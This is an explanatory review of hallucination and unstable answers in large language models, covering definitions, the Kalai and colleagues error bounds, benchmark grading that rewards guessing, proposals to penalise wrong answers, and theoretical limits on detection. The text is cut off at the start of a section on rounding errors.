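# Hallucination and Unstable Answers in Large Language Models, and Whether Expert Judgement Can Catch Implausible Claims

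## What hallucinations and unstable answers are

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Most of their answers are fluent and many are correct, but some are false. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that doesn't exist in the same tone it uses for a real one. Researchers call this a hallucination. They disagree about the exact definition, but most use the term for a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A second failure is run-to-run instability, where the same model gives materially different answers to the same question on separate runs.

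Hallucinations and unstable answers often occur together. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three were wrong. A reader who didn't know his birthday could still tell that at least two of the dates were wrong, but only by asking more than once.

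### How a model produces an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses the sequence so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all the probability goes to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many dates after "Adam Kalai was born on". The model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation on the longer text, so an early error can affect the rest of the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes models that "snowball" in this way, elaborating on a false premise because the elaboration fits what came before.

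Two stages of training set the probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts that text better. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024, *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*). Pretraining targets the patterns in the text and favours truth only indirectly, because people tend to write a true sentence more often than any particular false one. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with human ratings of its answers, to make it more useful and accurate and to keep out harmful material. It still works by assigning probabilities to tokens.

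Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to fitting a model to the distribution of language. They reject the common view that the fault lies in autocomplete, because any probability distribution over whole texts also determines a probability for each next word, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

There remains the matter of how the program picks a token. It could always take the most probable one. Usually it samples, that is, it chooses at random according to the probabilities, which makes the text more varied and more like human writing. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

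p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. In short, p_i is proportional to exp(z_i/T). A high T flattens the differences between candidates and a low T exaggerates them.

Suppose that someone asks a model for a person's birthday, and the model has four candidate dates with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1. (A real date usually takes several tokens, but this example treats each date as one.) The probability that two runs give the same date is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so they disagree 70% of the time. Halving the temperature doubles every z_i/T, which squares the four probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The new probabilities are roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and two runs disagree about 61% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top date approaches one, and so does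 the probability that two runs agree.

None of this arithmetic mentions which date is right. Put that in, and the picture looks like this:

| Temperature | Two runs disagree | Answer correct, if the top date is the true one | Answer correct, if the second date is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 53% | 30% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the second, less likely date is the true one, halving the temperature makes the model's answers more stable but no more accurate. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same wrong date every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

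Users of several newer models cannot lower the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, a 2026 post on a software vendor's support site. A bug report by siva01, a user of the web-publishing system Drupal, describes similar trouble with the sampling settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Even where the setting is available, a temperature of zero does not quite guarantee identical answers in practice, because of small numerical differences in the computer's calculations.

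### What counts as a hallucination

The older definitions compare the output with a text the user supplies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then applied it to any passage the source document does not support, even a true one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019.

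Once people began asking models questions without providing a source document, they judged hallucination against facts about the world instead. A model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hallucinates in this sense, because Jon Fosse won it.

These two tests can give opposite results for the same sentence. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address, its answer is correct about the world but counts as a hallucination when judged against the prompt.

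A third test is whether a claim is supported. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, counts as hallucination any unfaithful output that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. They classify each claim as true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model describes Freedonia, a country that exists only in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a capital called Freedstadt and a population of two million. A retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital, so the capital is a hallucination. The population is classified as "unknown", so it is not. Both inventions fail a test of support equally, and there seems little reason for a reader to treat them differently.

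Even the standard subtypes are not defined consistently. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source or prompt. An "extrinsic" hallucination was originally a statement that the source could not confirm, and it might well be true. Kalai and colleagues and Cossio instead use "extrinsic" for statements that conflict with the training data or with reality. A true detail missing from the source is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second. Readers need to know which definition a study used to interpret its rate of extrinsic hallucination.

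Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This would make results comparable, but it would not settle what to treat as the truth. They accept that open questions have no complete reference, so evaluators must make do with one such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date or a set of clinical guidelines.

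Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, false or unverified. An answer is "unverified" if it cites no source, or cites one that cannot settle the claim. This makes the definition very wide, since even a correct answer about voter registration would count as a hallucination if it had no citation. The definition has practical appeal in fields such as medicine, where no answer key covers every case. But it cannot be used to measure how well experts catch hallucinations, because if a competent expert's judgement determines what counts as a hallucination, the expert can never miss one. Measuring misses requires a standard of truth that does not depend on the judgement being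 tested.

Definitions also differ on whether confidence matters, as Norman and colleagues' clause about qualifying language suggests. Kim and colleagues argue that only a confident error should count as hallucination, and that "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe" belongs in a separate category. Their reason is that a confident falsehood gives readers no cue to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues more broadly that existing taxonomies classify the text and ignore the person reading it, so a hedged falsehood that the user discounts can get the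 same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors into two kinds. If some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding any hints, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If nothing produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation and suppose that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. In the four-date example, if the second date is the true one, the model would be wrong every time at zero temperature but sometimes right at a higher temperature, so its error would be a semantic illusion.

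The test is useful and needs only about ten rewordings to produce fairly stable labels, but one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. On the median question that Kim and colleagues labelled a semantic illusion, Google's Gemma answered correctly for only 17% of rewordings and Meta's Llama for 13%. A program choosing at random among ten options would pick the right one at least once in thirty independent tries about 96% of the time. Some apparently recoverable knowledge may therefore be luck, particularly when there are few plausible answers.

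### Lies, other errors and outdated facts

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to convince someone else it is true. Most hallucinations are not lies in this sense. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, which in February 2025 faithfully summarised an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers but presented it as fact. Nobody at Google meant to mislead, and Shao argues that the system had no belief or communicative goal behind the falsehood either. A false output alone does not show that a model lied, but it would at least resemble a lie if researchers found that the model's internal state marked the statement as false while its output asserted it.

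Hallucination is also narrower than error. Misspellings and offensive replies are errors, but they aren't plausible falsehoods. Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from poor planning in agents, which are models that take actions such as clicking through a website. An agent that reads a page correctly but then makes a poor choice has planned badly, while one that tries to click a "Submit" button that isn't on the page has hallucinated, because its action presupposes something false.

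They would also like to exclude cases where a model was uncertain all along and training pushed it to sound sure. Their own formal rule can't exclude these cases, because it depends only on whether the output contains a false claim, and a false claim looks the same whether it came from a wrong internal picture or from a habit of sounding confident. Kalai and colleagues treat that habit as a main reason why hallucinations persist.

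Outdated information can cause false answers, but whether these count as hallucinations depends on the definition. A model's training data stop at some date, and if an office changes hands after that, the model may still name the previous holder. The training data support that answer, but it is no longer true. Kalai and colleagues mention a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is an output that isn't grounded in the training data or prompt. The outdated answer is not a hallucination under that definition, but it is one if answers are judged against current facts. Kim and colleagues list missing current information among the causes of confabulation. It makes sense to judge the answer by how the model presented it, since "As of 2024, the minister was X" may be true even after the minister has changed, while "The minister is X" would be a false statement presented as fact.

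### The dispute over the name

Many writers dislike the word "hallucination", partly because of what it implies about the cause of the errors. In people, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a matching stimulus, so the word suggests that a model usually sees the world correctly, sometimes sees it wrongly, and could be corrected with better inputs. Pantsar and Fabry object that there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences at all, and that producing sentences is closer to action than to perception. Better inputs do help. Liu and colleagues accept that letting a model look up documents substantially reduces hallucinations, but they add that it can still misread what it retrieves or fail to reconcile it with what it learned in training.

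"Confabulation" comes from clinical work on memory, where it describes patients who fill a gap with a false story and no intent to deceive. The term points to missing knowledge as the cause. *Confabulation* (2024) lists its advantages: it implies no sensory experience, is kinder to people with mental illness, and signals that no malice is involved. Pantsar and Fabry object that memory confabulation concerns events in one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. In a survey of researchers cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% preferred "fabrication", which suggests the intent to deceive that advocates of "confabulation" were trying to avoid.

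The third candidate is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false. The word therefore describes how statements are produced, whereas "hallucination" refers to a class of bad results. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) concludes that the model produces true and false outputs by the same process, and a human decides afterwards which ones were hallucinations.

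Supporters of the word "bullshit" disagree about whose indifference to truth it describes. An early essay in the science magazine Undark (2023) attributed the intent to the designers, who built a system to impress its users without taking enough care over truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes "bullshit without bullshitter", since a process can reward convincing assertions without anyone intending anything. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It also counts hallucination, flattery of the user, half-truths and weasel words as forms of bullshit.

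Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications and fails even on its own terms. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), written for university teachers, Routledge asks for concepts that address specific kinds of bad output instead of "blanket moral judgements". Pantsar and Fabry reject the bullshit metaphor along with the others, and ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

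Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate. If so, "indifferent to truth" describes the pretraining target better than the finished model, which carries some information about what is true, even though its answers don't always reflect it. "Hallucination" will probably remain the label because it is already widely used, but it is safest to read it as a description of the output that implies nothing about the cause.

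One open question is why a language model trained on mostly true text produces falsehoods, and different ones on different days. Mathematicians can prove something about the cause in the case of birthdays. Another question is how to catch the falsehoods. Asking again exposes an answer that changes, as it did with Kalai's birthday, but not an error that the model repeats every time. Someone who knows the subject might find a claim implausible before looking anything up, provided that this skill works on machine-written text.

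## Mathematical results on why language models state falsehoods

Some hallucinations come from false sentences in the training data, since a model can reproduce a conspiracy theory that its training text contained. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would still generate certain kinds of falsehood even if its training text contained no errors. They released the proof as a preprint in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in Nature, includes a test of the remedy they propose.

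Any such proof must account for models that never err. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. But both are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of text the training documents were drawn from. The proof therefore has to show that a model that does this task well will make errors.

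### From generating answers to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues start from a yes-or-no problem that they call Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to label each text "valid" or "error". They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the examples are valid texts sampled from the training distribution p, and the other half are errors sampled uniformly at random from E.

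Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem, because it assigns a probability p̂(x) to every text x. The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of examples that this rule mislabels, and let err be the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely. Then

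err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures a mismatch between the model and the training distribution. If A is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. If the rule accepts an error, that text has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the classification problem, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the rule rejects some valid texts and δ is small, the model must put about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution gives those texts. Valid texts can account for only a little of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must belong to errors.

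A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date gets a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all. It classifies every wrong date correctly and the true date incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

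If the same model instead answers "I don't know" every time, and that counts as valid, it makes no errors. But it puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in this example's training distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore allows for a model that never errs, as long as δ is large.

The inequality holds for any model and any error-free training distribution. It is informative only when errors greatly outnumber valid texts, as they do with birthdays. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is too large for the bound to be useful. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound without the δ term.

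### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over text from the training distribution. Suppose that the developers multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and then rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A)·ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A))

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and δ is its absolute value. If a model puts 30% of its probability above the threshold while the training distribution puts 40% there, δ is 0.1, and raising s slightly would reduce the loss. A model with a sizeable δ is therefore still easy to improve, and training should improve it. This assumes that training can adjust the model in this way and that the training sample represents the distribution well enough.

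Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak form of calibration. They compare it to checking whether a weather forecaster's average prediction of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Ordinary calibration is stricter because it requires the forecasts to be right at every level of confidence. A model that abstains whenever its answer would be unreliable could be well calibrated in the ordinary sense and still have a large δ, because people rarely write "I don't know" in documents.

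The preprint includes OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. So the argument that δ is small applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. It doesn't guarantee that δ is small for a finished chatbot, because developers have deliberately moved the model away from the training distribution.

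### Facts that appear only once

The bound depends on err_iiv, so the next step is to find facts that nobody could classify well. Kalai and colleagues define "arbitrary facts" as questions whose answers follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know", and there is only one way to write each answer. Birthdays in a fixed format come close to meeting these conditions.

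Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate how much of this knowledge is missing from the training data. If a fifth of the examples in a sample concern something that appears only once, then about a fifth of future examples will probably concern something that hasn't appeared at all. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. It counts examples rather than distinct facts, so if a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is two in ten, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

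Training data contain no information about the birthdays they leave out. One can therefore imagine drawing those birthdays at random after training has finished, when the classifier's labels are already fixed. On these questions, the labels will be wrong half the time on average. Since the bound doubles err_iiv, the error rate should be at least about the share of missing facts, which the singleton rate estimates. With N training examples, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

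err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the true answer and "I don't know".

Take a singleton rate of 20%, with 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples. The term 2/|E| is about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7 and its square root is about 31,600, so the next term is 159.3/31,600, or another 0.5 points. The model must err on at least 18.9% of birthday questions, minus δ. With a million examples, the guaranteed rate falls to 7.7%:

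| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Guaranteed error rate, if δ = 0 | Highest error rate of a simple memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the term with √N is a margin for chance variation in the sample. The singleton rate may be a poor estimate of how much is missing, and the labels on unseen facts may happen to be right more than half the time. Both risks shrink as the sample grows, so the smaller dataset needs a larger margin, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. The 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty, for which the proof gives 6 ln(300N) and rounds 6 ln 300, about 34.2, up to 35.

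The last column comes from a matching upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every answer in its training data. For unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. So with a billion examples, the theorem gives the best possible error rate for a model with zero δ to within about one percentage point.

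In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, which did not include prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

The 19% figure rests on several assumptions that may not hold in actual use. The theorem's average weights questions by how often they arise in the training data, but users may ask about obscure people more or less often than that. The theorem covers models that depend only on the training examples, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that finds an obituary through web search. It also applies to arbitrary facts, and few facts are entirely arbitrary. However, real training data contain errors and state the same fact in many ways, and both could raise the error rate.

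The singleton rate also does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers mention a book or article in many places, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. The Nature article suggests that a neural network is a poor way to store such facts compared with a database of titles.

Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It represents the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. The training data wasn't missing anything in the ordinary sense, so adding more facts about the word would not have been the obvious fix.

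### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training is meant to remove confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues accept that it removes many, and they attribute the rest to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. They prove that under this grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

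"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards or have their own. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an abstention would probably score 3 or 4.

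Several of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which can reward bluffing even when the answer is wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about incentives and adds that such graders favour longer responses and often mark fluent errors as correct.

The mathematics here identifies the best strategy under a grading rule, but it doesn't show how strongly benchmark scores influence what companies build. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and one of their own examples suggests that it has limits. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it answered fewer questions correctly than the company's o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and declined to answer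 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and declined 2.6%.

Accuracy is a bad summary of these two models, since GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of the questions incorrectly and o4-mini 76.8%. If one point were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

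q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. Suppose that a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Confidence target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | Abstain |

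The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the Nature article. The error doesn't affect the 30% case, but it would matter for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. With a penalty of 2, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a model would gain by answering even though it is instructed to abstain below 75%.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues propose extending the idea by stating the penalty in the question itself, which the Nature article calls an "open rubric", and by applying the rule to the main benchmarks. A single model can adapt to stated penalties and do well under all of them, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model wins under some penalties and a bold one under others. They argue on OpenAI's website that a few extra tests of uncertainty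 won't change much while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

To test the proposal, they asked whether a penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The safeguard has a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it:

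| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When each error is penalized one point, the safeguard raises every score, whether or not the question includes the scoring rule, and the gain is often larger when it doesn't. The safeguard is therefore worthwhile mainly because of the penalty itself. Including the rule also improves the models' scores without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

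Stating the rule was not enough to make the models abstain when they should. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A benchmark with stated penalties can expose this overconfidence, but developers would still have to remove it through training, which the experiment did not include.

Accuracy scores also reflect both what a model can answer and how willing it is to try. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising caution or confident brevity can change the balance between hedged answers and confident errors without any change in difficulty. The effect can be large. When the question included an instruction to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It answered about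 another 62% of the questions but gained less than six percentage points in accuracy, so most of its earlier abstentions had been well judged.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) takes up the argument about incentives and reports both coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini has 37% coverage and 57% risk, while o4-mini has 97% coverage and 79% risk. Reporting both numbers avoids having to choose a penalty, but it doesn't produce the single ranking that leaderboards are meant to provide.

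A model could score perfectly on a benchmark that states its penalties for wrong answers and still misjudge when to guess in ordinary use, because users rarely give a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A deployed model has to work out from the question alone that a wrong guess about a lift's load limit could do much more harm than one about an acronym.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

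In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a separate argument that no amount of training or better grading could remove hallucinations. They define a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. Both are computable, meaning that a computer program could calculate their outputs. They prove that no model can learn every computable function, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

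The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. It lists all the possible models and all the possible questions, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 100 is then wrong on question 100 and on every question after it. Since every model is on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives this version, which is slightly stronger than the original because a single ground truth makes all the models wrong.

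The weakness of this argument is that it defines the truth as whatever the models don't say. Nothing in the proof connects that truth to birthdays, court cases or drug doses. In Suzuki and colleagues' version, the ground truth cannot be computable, because otherwise a program that computed it would be on the list and would never be wrong. Xu and colleagues keep the truth computable, but in their most general theorem they let it depend on how the model learns. They argue that the real world contains their formal one and is more complicated, so real models must hallucinate too. This shows that each model fails at some possible task, but not that people ask about that task.

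Cossio concludes from the theorem that models can't remove their own hallucinations and so need outside help, such as document retrieval or human review. They may need such help, but the theorem is a poor reason to think so. A model combined with a fixed collection of documents is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too.

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of failures can have a tiny probability. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but those make up only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

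They then prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the ground truth. The proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for anything else. Long questions are rare enough to ignore, and a large enough training set will contain nearly all the short ones that people ask.

This guarantee is as far from practice as the theorem it counters. It assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that future questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters, far more than anyone could collect. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case without assuming something about the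 structure of language or the world. They argue that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument, but they don't claim that real developers could achieve the guarantee.

That is compatible with the singleton bound. If the distribution of questions is fixed, fewer facts remain unseen as the data grows, so the singleton rate and the bound both fall towards zero. With any realistic amount of data, however, many facts appear only once.

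Kalai and colleagues give a simpler objection to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It returns "Au" when asked for the chemical symbol for gold, computes 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. By the same reasoning, a model asked to break a cipher that is too hard for it can decline instead of stating a falsehood.

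The disagreement is over whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. In the diagonal argument, the correct answer can be any string that the listed models didn't produce, so abstaining is another wrong output. If a hallucination is a falsehood presented as fact, a model can avoid it by abstaining, and hallucination is not inevitable. Still, a model with finite training data seems bound to be unable to answer some questions. The gold-and-arithmetic program avoids errors but is nearly useless, and it doesn't settle how much a broadly useful model would have to abstain.

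### Detecting hallucinations automatically

If models don't reliably abstain, another program might catch their errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is possible in principle. Its setup has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector isn't told which one is real. The detector receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and it can check whether the model would output any given statement. At each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that at least one of the model's possible outputs is false. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some finite step onward.

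They prove that this is possible exactly when a program could work out which world is the real one from true statements alone. This old problem, known as language identification, is unsolvable for most collections of worlds, because true statements rule out only the worlds in which at least one of them would be false, so they can never rule out a world in which all of them are true and some further statements are true as well.

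A simple example shows how a detector fails. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only those up to some number are. The model outputs every statement, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true. A detector that has seen only statements 1 to 50, however many times, cannot determine whether the true statements end there or go on forever. An adversary can repeat those 50 until the detector reports hallucination, then introduce new statements until it reports none, then repeat those, and so on, so that the detector never settles on an answer.

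Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. Detection is possible there because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right world. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but the example shows that detection isn't always impossible. In a subject with sufficient known structure, true examples may be enough for detection.

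Detection becomes possible for any countable list of worlds if the detector eventually sees every statement, each correctly labelled true or false. The detector checks each statement labelled false and reports hallucination if the model would output it. Any false statement the model would output eventually appears with its label, so the detector will find it. The result has a precedent in a 1967 theorem by Mark Gold, which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates. Gold's theorem shows that true and false examples together are enough to identify any language in a countable collection.

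Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, and they emphasise labels from experts. The proof only requires the labels to be correct, so they could also come from an instrument or a software test. It also requires them to cover every false statement eventually, and it doesn't estimate how long that takes. In the Is-It-Valid problem, the training set also includes labelled errors but is limited, and a classifier still does no better than chance on a birthday that isn't in the data. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a reliable detector needs, how much computation it would take, and whether it would work if some labels were wrong.

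Karbasi and colleagues' definition also doesn't fit real models well. Under ordinary sampling, every token has a probability above zero, so almost any sentence is a possible output and almost any model "hallucinates" by their definition. A user would want to know how often a model hallucinates, or whether a particular answer is false. They suggest a detector that reports only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, but leave it as an open problem.

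## Experiments on why answers change and what disagreement reveals

A user who doubts an answer can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Whether a change is a warning sign depends on its cause. The usual cause is the random sampling of tokens, but an answer can also change because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, a small difference in the question's wording, or an unannounced update to the model.

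### Rounding errors at temperature zero

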